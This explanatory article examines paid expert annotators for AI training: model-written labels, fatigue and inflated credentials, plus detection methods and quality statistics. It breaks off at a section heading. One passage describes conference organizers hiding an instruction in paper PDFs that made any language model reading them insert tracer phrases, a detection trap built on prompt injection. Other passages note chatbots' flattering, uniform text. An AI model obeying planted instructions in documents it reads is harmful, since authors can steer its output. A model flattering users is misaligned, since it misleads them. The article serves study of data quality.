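# Quality failures among paid expert annotators: model-written labels, fatigue and unverified credentials

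## What paid expert annotators do and how their work is checked

A paid expert annotator is someone hired for their claimed specialist knowledge to write or judge data for artificial intelligence (AI). For example, a doctor might compare two chatbot answers about a drug interaction, or a lawyer might list what a sound contract review must contain. AI developers use this work to train language models, the text-generating systems behind products like ChatGPT, and to measure how well those models perform. In both uses, the annotator's judgment is the standard of correctness, so a mistake is treated as correct until somebody notices it.

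### Recruiters, numbers and pay

Developers reach most expert annotators through intermediaries. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) adds Turing and Scale AI, the owner of Outlier, and describes them recruiting bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors.

Mercor has the best-documented figures. Its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, according to a financial document reported by The Information and relayed in Chinese by 茄子 in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂* (2026). Roughly two-thirds of revenue goes to contractors. By June, annualized revenue had passed $2 billion, according to a post by co-chief executive Brendan Foody cited in SiliconANGLE's *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (2026). Payouts to contractors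 were $1.5 million a day in November 2025, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*. By August 2026 they were more than $4 million a day to 30,000 contractors, according to Lora Kelley's New York Times article, republished in Malaysia by The Star as *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). These figures are consistent, since $4 million a day is about $1.5 billion a year, close to two-thirds of $2 billion. They also imply an average of about $133 per contractor per day, which suggests that most work part-time.

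Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, claims that Mercor's network has more than five million experts. Thirty thousand is 0.6% of five million. The number that matters for label quality is the size of the expert pool, meaning all the people available to a project who are competent to judge a given kind of item. For a narrow question in cardiology or tax law, the pool may be a handful of people.

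Pay varies widely. Technical.ly's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) reports rates of $100 an hour or more, and Bianet reports $150 or more, but these are near the top of the range. On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, the front page of a job board that earns referral fees, showed a median of $50 across 3,262 advertised hourly rates. For law, medicine and finance, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* put Surge AI's median at $300 and that of a smaller platform, Volga Partners, at $24. Some of that gap arises because the category is loose. It also includes a job for a mineral exploration geophysicist at $80 to $90 an hour, listed in AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert*. Advertised rates also don't account for unpaid time. Outlier workers in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of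 Gig Workers* estimated that they made between $4 and $7 an hour once they included it.

### From general raters to specialists

Earlier annotation work required literacy and patience more than professional training. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) describes journalists on Outlier who earned $17 to $35 an hour rating anonymised chats for accuracy, grammar and tone. One of them, Eliza Partika, worked in half-hour blocks and looked up any science or mathematics that came up. This method works for facts that can be looked up, but it helps much less with a diagnosis or a valuation, where each fact may be correct and the reasoning still bad.

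Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers*, a feature published by The Verge and New York Magazine in March 2026. A Chinese version appeared as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). He traces the change in demand to a worry inside the industry that progress would level off. Chatbots trained on general ratings had become good at sounding clever but remained too unreliable for serious use. Software was the exception, because a computer can automatically check whether code compiles and does what it should, and a model can learn from those checks by trial and error. There is no such test for a financial analysis, so developers have tried to create tests for work like this by paying professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work in their field looks like.

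Foody, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha founded Mercor in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies. Dzieza reports that it changed its business after AI developers kept asking for professionals who could produce data. Data companies now advertise for chefs, archivists, private detectives and police sergeants as well as lawyers. Foody expects demand to keep growing as models improve, because each occupation has working methods that no model has picked up. He sells this labour, so his forecast calls for some caution. Dzieza also reports that some researchers think simulated software environments could replace human feedback in some settings. Mercor has bought a company that builds such environments.

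### One task from start to finish

Recruitment can be quick. Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* listing, at $50 to $60 an hour, requires a CV, a three-minute conversation with an AI interviewer and a short paid assessment. A recruit writing in The Spinoff sent a CV, verified an identity document, watched a video, read long guidelines on rating answers for accuracy, instruction following, style and safety, and then took an online test. The onboarding took seven or eight hours and paid US$350. One of Dzieza's interviewees also had to accept a background check and monitoring software. An identity check doesn't confirm that a recruit holds the degree on their CV.

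Project Lily, an OpenAI project, shows the basic form of the work. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who read a real ChatGPT user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of responses. Part of their job is to make the chatbot less sycophantic. Cox calls them contractors rather than specialists, but expert projects follow much the same steps and require harder judgments.

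In a hypothetical task, a doctor compares two model answers to a question from a user who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and has just been prescribed the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The user wants to know whether the two are safe together. Answer A warns that the antibiotic can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding, and advises calling the prescriber before the first dose. Answer B is longer and friendlier, but it wrongly treats the combination as harmless. The doctor picks A, which creates a preference label, a record that one model answer was judged better than another.

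The doctor then writes a sentence of explanation or, on many projects, a rubric, which is a written list of criteria for scoring answers. In this case, an answer might earn five points for mentioning the bleeding risk, three for telling the user to contact the prescriber and two for listing the signs of a bleed. Any later answer to the same question can then be scored out of ten. Large projects often divide this labour. Dzieza met people who write rubrics, others who grade those rubrics, others who apply them to chatbot answers and others who write the ideal answer. Most did not know which developer the work was for.

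A reviewer, usually another contractor, then checks the choice and the reasoning in some of the finished tasks. If the reviewer opens one task in ten at random, nine in ten faulty labels go through unread. Reviewing every task is expensive at the scale of these projects. An internal document obtained by Cox (2026) for *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* mentions projects with more than ten thousand contractors. Reviewers there also look for colleagues who use AI, and employers have dismissed several people for it. A screenwriter whose account Longreads excerpted waited in line on a 24-hour Zoom call to discuss a task with a reviewer.

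The label then goes to the developer, who may use it to train a reward model. This is a second model that gives any answer a number, r, meant to predict how much a human judge would like it. The usual formula comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 for paired comparisons of all kinds:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the reward model scores A two points above B, the formula gives A an 88% chance of winning. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more likely. The penalty for each label is −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the recorded choice. The doctor chose A, so the penalty is 0.13. If the doctor had clicked B by mistake, the penalty would have been 2.13, and the training step would have lowered A's score and raised B's. The calculation doesn't take into account who clicked or why. The developer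 then has the language model write new answers and adjusts it towards those the reward model scores highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The developer can instead use the question and rubric to test a new model. It keeps both out of training, gives the question to the model, and reports the share of rubric points the answer earns. If the rubric is faulty, that score misstates how good the model is.

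### Gold items, agreement and kappa

Besides reading samples, a project manager can mix in gold items, which are tasks whose correct answer is known, and see how often each annotator gets them right. (These are different from what workers call a "golden output", the ideal answer that an expert writes for a model to learn from.) The manager can also give the same item to several people and record inter-annotator agreement, or how often they give it the same label.

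Raw agreement flatters annotators, because two people who click at random between two answers will agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this. It is a measure of agreement with the agreement expected by chance taken out; 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose two doctors each judge the same 100 pairs:

| | Doctor 2 chose A | Doctor 2 chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 chose A | 45 | 10 | 55 |
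| Doctor 1 chose B | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 35 = 80 pairs, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each chose A 55% of the time and B 45% of the time. Two people with those habits and no common knowledge would agree on 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.505 of the pairs. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

κ = (0.80 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.60

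Correcting for chance agreement can reverse a ranking. If the doctors had both chosen A on 85 pairs, both chosen B on 5 and disagreed on 10, five in each direction, raw agreement would be higher, at 0.90. But each doctor would have chosen A 90% of the time, so chance agreement would be 0.82 and kappa would fall to 0.44.

Neither number measures accuracy. Two doctors who learned the same outdated guideline will agree with each other and be wrong together.

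### When nobody holds the answer key

Gold items need a known answer, and the tasks for which developers hire experts often have none. One reason is that, as Dzieza notes, there is no objective test of whether an advertisement or a financial analysis is good, and two competent bankers may prefer different analyses.

Laboratories sometimes want only problems that their models cannot yet solve, which makes answers harder to check. Mercor asks workers to write such "stumpers". A new problem of this kind has no published solution, so its answer key is whatever the author believes. Other experts can confirm the answer, but if a task takes two hours and the rate is $100 an hour, a gold item on which three specialists have to agree costs $600. A manager who keeps only the items on which specialists agree will also tend to keep the easier ones, and an annotator can do well on those while failing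 on the hard items that make up the paid work.

The remaining method is the cross-check, which compares one annotator's label with the judgment of another qualified person. It works only if the two do not make the same mistakes.

### Assumed accuracies

Later calculations all use the same assumptions. Each item has two options, equally likely to be the better one, so a coin toss is right 50% of the time. An expert is right 85% of the time and a language model 75%. Their errors are independent, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. On 400 such items, the results would be as follows.

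| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert right | 255 | 85 | 340 |
| Expert wrong | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Total | 300 | 100 | 400 |

The expert and the model would give the same label on 270 items, or 67.5%. Two experts of this quality would agree 74.5% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.49. Fairly good annotators can therefore have a middling kappa.

These figures are illustrative assumptions, not measurements. Real accuracy depends on the field and the difficulty of the item. Current models beat specialists on some tasks, and for those the 85 and the 75 would be swapped, so a label copied from a model could be more accurate than the expert's own. It would still not be the second opinion that the developer paid for. Independence is probably the weakest assumption, since a misleading question tends to mislead everybody.

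### Three ways to lose the judge

When an annotator wrongly picks answer B, the error looks the same in the data file whatever caused it, but the remedy depends on the cause.

A model-written label is a judgment that a person submits as their own although a language model produced all or most of it. With the figures above, this lowers accuracy from 85% to 75%, however well qualified the person is. If several annotators consult the same model, their errors are also no longer independent.

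Even a suitable annotator can suffer from fatigue, a temporary fall in performance that comes from continued work and that rest can reverse. Drift is a gradual change, from any cause, in how an annotator applies the same labels. For example, a doctor may become more lenient about missing warnings over several weeks, and rest may not reverse the change.

An unqualified annotator makes too many errors from the first item, and rest does not reduce them. Such annotators usually get the work through credential inflation, which here means claiming degrees, jobs or skills that they do not have or that do not cover the task. Honest people can also claim credentials that do not cover the task. For example, a dermatologist who accepts the warfarin question has a real medical degree but may know little more about managing blood thinners than the reviewer does.

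## How often annotators hand in a language model's judgment

A cardiologist with a real degree can answer the warfarin question by pasting both chatbot answers into another chatbot and copying its verdict. The developer then pays a specialist's rate for a judgment it could have generated itself. Researchers have measured how often ordinary crowd workers use models in their work. There is much less evidence about paid experts, and most of it comes from dismissals and interviews.

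### Why annotators turn to a model

Pay per task gives annotators the most obvious reason to hand in a model's judgment, because every minute saved raises their hourly earnings. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found that crowd workers who admitted using a model finished a writing task in 21.9% less time than those who did not, equivalent to a 28% rise in hourly pay on a fixed fee.

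Many expert projects pay by the hour instead. Mercor's generalist listing offers 10 to 20 hours a week on an hourly contract. Contractors on these projects earn nothing extra by working faster unless they bill for time they didn't work, but using a model still saves them effort. Effort may also matter more than speed in some low-paid tasks. In a short online survey for *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) found that suspected model users took a median of 606.5 seconds, against 372 for everyone else. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.118), but it doesn't support the idea that suspected model users were rushing.

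Time limits add pressure under either arrangement. If a project allows 30 minutes for a rubric that takes a careful lawyer 45, the lawyer can work 15 minutes unpaid, submit a less thorough rubric or ask a model for a draft. Many of these workers are already short of time. Bianet describes full-time employees who do the work on top of their jobs, alongside laid-off professionals and new graduates in a bad job market. Few have much reason to protect a long relationship with the client. Longreads published a prediction that any particular job will last only until machines can imitate it.

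Annotators may also be tempted to use a model when an item is hard or confusing. A dermatologist facing a question about blood thinners can decline it and lose the fee, guess, or ask a model. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) describes a survey of crowd workers in which many reported using a model when they found the instructions unclear. The most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts. Xu and Malkin found less suspected use in a longer survey, with 2% of people in a ten-minute survey and 8% in a five-minute one. This is weak evidence about the effect of task length, because each group had 50 people, so the difference is one person against four, and a ten-minute survey is a poor guide to a six-hour shift of writing rubrics.

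### From polishing to delegation

Annotators use models to different degrees. A doctor in Ankara might judge the warfarin answers in Turkish and have a model translate the explanation into English. Another might ask a model which antibiotics interact with warfarin, then choose between the answers unaided. Both doctors made the judgment themselves. A doctor who copies the model's verdict without reading it, or who reads it before judging and simply accepts it, has submitted a model-written label.

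*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) makes a similar distinction for academic studies. It uses "partial mediation" for selective help with translation or wording, and "full delegation" for software agents that complete a study with little or no human oversight. Xu and Malkin saw no participants using such agents in July and August 2025, before the agents were widely available.

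In preference work, an annotator may use a model for only the choice or only the explanation. A measurement based on detecting machine-written text would count a doctor who honestly picks answer A but has a model write the explanation, even though the preference label is sound. It would also miss a doctor who copies the model's choice and types two clumsy sentences to support it.

Buyers also differ in how much AI use they allow. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, asked researchers when it is acceptable for crowd workers to use a model. Of the 120 who answered, 14 said never and 61 accepted it in some circumstances, most often for polishing language. OpenAI's projects are stricter. An internal document obtained by Cox bars reviewers from using even Grammarly or AI translation. A reviewer dismissed from such a project for "using AI" may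 therefore still have made the judgment themselves.

### Measurements on crowd platforms

The best evidence comes from studies that examined what workers submitted and how they entered it. The first well-known estimate is from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers $1 to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words. They expected this to take around four minutes, or $15 an hour. They chose the task partly because it is laborious for a person and easy for a model.

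Around 1 June 2023, the researchers collected 48 summaries from 44 workers and kept 46 after removing duplicates. They trained a classifier on summaries that people had written before ChatGPT and summaries that ChatGPT had produced from the same instructions. The classifier put the probability of machine authorship above 50% for 21 of the 46 summaries, or 46%. With a stricter cut-off of 98%, it flagged 15, or 33%. The widely repeated figure of "33 to 46%" comes from these two results.

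The range comes from moving the cut-off, and it understates the uncertainty from such a small sample. The 95% confidence intervals are 31% to 61% for the higher figure and 20% to 45% for the lower. Keystroke records gave the result some support. They showed that five workers typed their whole summary in the box, and the classifier marked all five summaries as human-written.

The larger study, published in *Communications of the ACM* in March 2025, used the same task on Prolific, a platform that caters to researchers. Veselovsky and colleagues collected the data for both rounds in July 2023, according to their preprint. In the first round, which had 161 workers in the published version and gave them no instruction about models, three ways of counting produced estimates of model use between 33.3% and 35.4%.

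The second round randomly assigned 720 people to nine versions of the task. Some workers saw a direct request not to use a model, and others an indirect one asking them to use their own words. Some got the abstract as an image, so that they could not copy its text, and others found copying and pasting disabled. The classifier's estimates of model use were:

| | No barrier | Abstract shown as image | Copy and paste disabled |
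|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request and a barrier together cut estimated model use by a little over two-fifths. Either one alone reduced it much less, and the indirect request without a barrier had no visible effect. Each group had only about 80 people, so differences of two or three points between similar groups mean little. Asking people afterwards was not a good substitute for measurement, since only 11 of the 31 workers whom the strictest signs marked as model users admitted it.

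More recent studies found very different rates depending on where they recruited. In mid-2025, Xu and Malkin gave the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy to 50 people on Prolific and 49 on Mechanical Turk, with the same screening rules. The share who admitted using a model, or whose copying and pasting suggested it, was 8% on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. About two-fifths of the Mechanical Turk participants also came from closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together or were the same person.

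Two other studies support a low figure for Prolific and similar services. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analyzed keystrokes from 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025. About 9% submitted text that they could not have typed themselves, despite measures to deter this. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific paid for that study and built the detection tool, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

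The rates of a third in 2023 and under a tenth in 2025 don't establish a decline, because the tasks and detection methods differed. Language models are well suited to summarising abstracts, the 2023 task, whereas the 2025 survey asked for opinions that people already had. The 2023 task may be the better comparison for expert annotation, since writing a rubric or justifying a preference also requires careful prose about a difficult text. But rates differed tenfold between two platforms running the same survey, so there is no single "crowd worker rate" to apply to doctors and lawyers.

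### What workers and researchers report

Surveys of workers are weaker evidence because they depend on the workers' honesty and memory. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) found that 34% of participants reported using a model to help answer open-ended survey questions. According to Zulkey, the study had around 800 participants, all recruited on Prolific, and 40% had taken seven or more surveys in the previous 24 hours. The researchers promised participants that admitting to using a model would not affect their eligibility for future studies.

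This 34% counts people who had ever used a model this way, while the similar figure from the summarisation studies counts summaries. About a quarter of the participants said they did so sometimes, and fewer than a tenth very often. If someone who uses a model "sometimes" does it for one answer in five, the share of affected answers is far below 34%. But the 11 admissions out of 31 in the summarisation study suggest that many users don't report it.

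The survey by Velutharambath and colleagues is even less direct evidence of what annotators do, because it relies on researchers' reports. Between August 2025 and March 2026, they questioned 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 reported having seen model-written ones. This figure doesn't show how common such answers were, because a researcher who found one suspicious reply among a thousand counts the same as one who had to discard half a dataset.

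The figure could be too high, because people worried about the problem were more likely to respond, or too low, because some use may have gone undetected. Among respondents with more than five years' experience, 60% had seen such answers. Six of the 44 had left the suspected answers in their data without any special treatment.

### Dismissals on OpenAI projects

For a September 2026 report in 404 Media, Cox spoke to three paid AI trainers working as contractors on various OpenAI projects. Two said that employers had removed people for using AI. One said they saw it "all the time", and that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Contractors also post examples of text in work chat channels to ask whether they are AI, and one contractor said the answer is usually yes.

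One contractor admitted to using a language model on the job and shared what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They told Cox, "I just needed a little boost," and said they had felt no joy in the work. Their explanation did not involve an hourly rate or a time limit.

Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. A company spokesperson replied that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI on a task. The spokesperson did not say how many people Mercor had removed.

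These accounts show that the practice exists and that employers punish it, but they do not give a rate. If a project removed 100 of its 10,000 contractors for using a model, the true rate would be 1% if reviewers caught every user and 10% if they caught one in ten. If half of the removals were mistakes, either estimate would be halved. A stricter project could also report more dismissals than a lax one while having less misuse. Reviewers' instructions for spotting AI affect both how many users they catch and how many contractors they wrongly flag. Contractors' impressions are no more reliable, since people remember the cases that led to an argument.

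### The nearest figures for credentialed experts

No one appears to have published a measurement of how often paid expert annotators submit model-written labels. Mercor and its competitors may have measured this privately, since they hold the work logs.

The closest measurement concerns researchers reviewing papers for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The conference let some reviewers use language models for limited purposes and banned others from using them, and all of the banned reviewers had agreed to this. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers hid an instruction in each paper's PDF that told any language model reading it to include two particular phrases in the review. Each pair came from a dictionary of 170,000 phrases, so a reviewer was very unlikely to write both by accident.

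The organizers found 795 violations by 506 reviewers, about 1% of all reviews. Fifty-one of those reviewers had used a model in more than half of their reviews. The 1% is a minimum because the trap caught only people who gave the PDF to a model and left the phrases in the result. Even in tests, the models did not always follow the instruction, though most did so more than 80% of the time. The 1% is also a share of all reviews, including those by people who were allowed to use a model. If the ban covered half the reviews, the detected rate among those would be about 2%.

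These reviewers had a lot to lose, since the conference rejected 497 papers over violations by reviewers attached to them. An annotator risks a part-time contract, which may deter less, but is also watched more closely and may find the work more interesting than reviewing a fifth conference paper. The case shows that expertise and an explicit promise don't eliminate the behavior, but it can't be used to estimate how common the behavior is at Mercor or Scale AI.

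A smaller share of the researcher survey's own respondents, 9 of 155 (5.8%), said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of it. The survey was about people using generative AI to fill in questionnaires, and nobody had asked the respondents not to use it.

### Whether a model-written label is worse

An annotator caught using a model can reply that the label was good, perhaps better than their own would have been, and some of the evidence supports this. In the Prolific summarisation study, texts classified as synthetic kept 40.1% of the keywords that carried essential information, compared with 31.2% for human texts. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, participants flagged by keystroke analysis outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations.

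Annotators may also give worse answers on their own than a model would. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of participants gave useless replies, such as "traffic jam" in answer to a question about data policy. Another contractor who has worked on models for several AI companies told Cox that they either choose responses at random or pick the worst one on purpose. Under the accuracies assumed earlier, someone who would otherwise click at random, and be right 50% of the time, would do less damage by copying a chatbot's verdict, which is right 75% of the time.

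But fluent text doesn't guarantee that an annotator did the rest of the task carefully. Among the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using a model, 67.4% passed a simple reading check, compared with 90.9% of the others, although the current versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly. Xu and Malkin suspect that these people used a model for the writing and clicked carelessly through the multiple-choice questions. Expert annotators may be tempted to do the same when a task asks for both a choice and an explanation.

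The defence looks most plausible on items where experts disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that agreement between subject-matter experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts where language models disagreed with each other. For a balanced two-option task with equally accurate experts and independent errors, 60% agreement would mean that each expert was right only 72% of the time, slightly less than the 75% assumed for a model. But because the models disagreed on those texts, a copied verdict would depend on which chatbot the annotator used.

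Even if the model is as good as the expert, the developer has reason to object, because it could have run the model itself, as Veselovsky and colleagues pointed out in the Mechanical Turk study. One of the researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues similarly said that "if LLM-generated output suffices, there is no reason to crowdsource". An expert who charges $100 an hour and spends half an hour on a comparison costs $50. A developer willing to accept a model's judgment could get one for far less, and would know that it came from a model.

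The developer wanted its $50 to buy information that the model did not already have. On the 400 hypothetical items from earlier, the expert (assumed to be right 85% of the time) and the model (75%) agree on 270, and on those they are right 94% of the time. They disagree on the other 130, and the expert is right on 85 of these, or 65%. An honest expert label therefore corrects many of the model's mistakes and separates the items that are probably settled from those that need another look.

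Now suppose the expert copies the model. The two labels agree on all 400 items and are right on 300. A developer who believes the judgments are independent will be 94% confident in each label, although only 75% of them are correct.

Information theory puts a number on the loss. A bit is the amount of information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers. A label that is right with probability p provides

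I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. The model alone provides 0.19. The model and an independent expert together provide 0.49, which is the average of I(0.94) over the items where they agree and I(0.65) over those where they disagree. The expert has added 0.30 bits per item, and a copy adds none.

The argument still holds even when the model is the better judge. If the two accuracies are swapped, so that the model is right 85% of the time and the expert 75%, the model alone provides 0.39 bits and the pair still provides 0.49. The weaker expert adds only 0.10 bits, and the developer should usually side with the model when the two disagree, but the expert still shows where the model's answer is doubtful. A developer might reasonably decide that 0.10 bits isn't worth $50, but it can't make that decision sensibly if the expert's labels are secretly the model's own.

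If the expert and the model tend to make the same mistakes, the expert's own label will add less than these figures suggest, and a label copied from the model will still add nothing.

Copying a model's answers is especially harmful when a developer wants experts to judge problems that its own model got wrong. The model's accuracy on those problems is far below its general 75%, so an annotator who consults it will mostly return the original mistakes as expert judgments. A different model may do better, but the annotator has no easy way to know.

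Relying on a model's judgment is also risky when annotators assess tone. Zhang and colleagues compared human survey answers written before ChatGPT with model-generated ones, and found the models' text more uniform and more positive, particularly about social groups. Contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily have to judge whether ChatGPT is being too flattering, and if they hand that question to a chatbot, it may have the same fault.

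A model-written label can cause problems even when it is correct. The Decoder's *AI text floods one of the most important human data sources* points out that OpenAI's rules forbid using its models' output to train competing products. If a contractor pastes in ChatGPT's explanation while working for a rival developer, that developer may unknowingly break those rules.

These objections don't apply to experts who work openly with models. Ten of the researchers who answered Velutharambath and colleagues' question would accept a worker checking a model's draft. A developer can order and price that service, mark the resulting labels as checked drafts, and give less weight to agreement between the expert and the draft, since the expert saw the draft first.

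## Detecting model use in text and in bare choices

A developer can ban model-written labels, or pay less for them, only if it can identify them. Software now recognises machine prose very well when it is as long as a two-page rubric, which contains hundreds of choices of wording. But a single click on answer A looks the same whether the annotator thought about the question or asked a chatbot.

### Style, speed and paste logs

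According to the instructions that Cox obtained, reviewers on OpenAI's projects may not use GPTZero, a commercial detector, or any similar tool, because such tools "are not reliable". Instead, they must "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". The clues include repetitive words, punctuation typical of chatbots (such as too many em dashes) and work finished very quickly.

Reviewers must also not tell annotators why they suspect AI use, since people who know what gives them away can hide it. This makes sense as a precaution against cheating, but it means that an honest lawyer who is suspected for using em dashes has no way to answer the accusation.

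Academic researchers look for much the same signs. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 researchers had seen model-written answers. Of these, 28 mentioned an AI-like writing style, 28 unusually fast completion, 19 answers that were too fluent or generic, and 14 strong similarity between workers. Fourteen had found leftover markup, the formatting symbols that chatbots produce, which is fairly clear evidence because few people type it by hand. Only five had used an automatic detector.

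Speed is weaker evidence of model use than its popularity suggests. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected model users took, if anything, longer than everyone else. A lawyer who has already reviewed fifty similar contracts will be fast without a model. Velutharambath and colleagues defend speed as a sign of low effort, whatever the cause. Speed is therefore a reason to check the work again, but it doesn't show that a model wrote it.

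Logs of keystrokes and pastes show how an annotator entered text. If 300 words arrive in a single paste, they were written elsewhere, but the log doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote them, and many professionals draft in a word processor. An annotator who reads a chatbot's answer on a phone and types it out leaves a log much like an honest worker's. Of the 31 surveyed researchers who had seen model use and had taken precautions against it, ten disabled copying and pasting, which is a real nuisance for an expert writing a long rubric.

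### How accurate detectors have become

The simplest detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model, since models tend to produce likely words. The better commercial ones are neural networks trained on large collections of human and machine writing. These are now reliable on long English texts.

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 36,427 documents from collections whose texts average about 750 words. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI and flagged none of 9,687 English texts known to be human-written. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model that the researchers simply asked for a verdict, also caught 97% and flagged one human text.

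One of the researchers works for Pangram, but a separate test had a similar result. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of 200 human texts. With no errors in 200 texts, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, while with none in 9,687 the limit is about 0.03%. GPTZero advertises a false-positive rate of 0.08%, as quoted in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026).

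Good detectors can still disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared an older version of Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as AI. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles (kappa = 0.76). In 108 of these, Pangram labelled the article as AI and GPTZero did not.

Much of what annotators write is also far shorter than 750 words, like the single sentence the doctor in the warfarin example adds to explain the choice. According to *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human passages of 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) can give a very different rate at 20 tokens. The scores of human texts spread out as the texts get shorter, so more of them can cross the threshold by chance. The paper proposes that detectors return "not enough text" in such cases.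 It also cites a comparison of 13 detectors whose false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%, so a buyer can't rely on one detector just because others do well.

A detector's accuracy also depends on the language. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested freely downloadable detectors on Kazakh, and one flagged 81.4% of human passages as machine-written. A detector that the researchers trained on Kazakh separated human and machine text almost perfectly, so the problem was using a detector on a language it was not built for. A developer that hires doctors in Almaty would need to check how well its detector works on their language before dismissing any of them.

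Edited text is even harder to detect. Desai and colleagues included human texts that a model had rewritten or polished, and the best general-purpose models correctly identified about four in five as AI-edited. Some of these edits changed only about 2% of the words. Detectors can label such texts "mixed", but a buyer who acts on that label will accuse more innocent people. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero on admissions essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. When the researchers counted "mixed" verdicts as AI and also accepted low-confidence verdicts, the false-positive rate rose about tenfold.

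This is a problem for any project that allows model use for polishing but bans other uses. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) states the problem for academic reviewers in its title. OpenAI's stricter ban for its reviewers is simpler to state, but enforcing it requires detecting very light edits.

For expert judgment, the most important case is a doctor who takes a chatbot's verdict and explains it in their own words. Desai and colleagues tested something similar with stories that people had written from a model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, identified the ideas as machine-made in 98% of the stories, compared with 64% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 30% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Detection would probably be less accurate for annotators' explanations, because a story has a plot and characters that can reveal the use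 of a model, while either a doctor or a chatbot could come up with a reason like "A is safer because B ignores the bleeding risk".

### What a false accusation costs

Even a low false-positive rate per text can affect many people, because each annotator submits many texts. Suppose that 9,000 honest contractors each write 100 explanations long enough to test, and that the detector's errors are independent. If it wrongly flags 0.01% of texts, about 1% of the contractors, or 90 people, will get at least one false flag. If it wrongly flags 0.5%, about 39%, or 3,500 people, will. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of recent news articles that Pangram classified as human-written, although some of the flagged articles may have been written by AI.

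If the project acted only after three flags, the 39% would fall to 1.4%, or about 130 people. The instruction to judge the overall pattern therefore has some statistical support. But the calculation assumes that errors are independent, and a detector's errors about one person are probably related. Someone who writes stiff, formal English will do so in all 100 explanations and may be flagged repeatedly.

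The penalties can be severe. Mercor removes people for confirmed model use but did not tell Cox what it counts as confirmation. Of the 44 researchers in the survey, 17 had rejected submissions, 17 had blocked workers and seven had withheld payment, mostly based on style and speed. Thirteen had taken no action.

A wrong dismissal also hurts the buyer, who can easily replace one of ten thousand generalists but may not find another cardiologist who knows the relevant guidelines. A detector's result on a long English text is good enough to decide whose work a second specialist should read first. On its own, it is a poor reason to end a contract, particularly if the annotator can't see the evidence.

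### Why a click gives so little away

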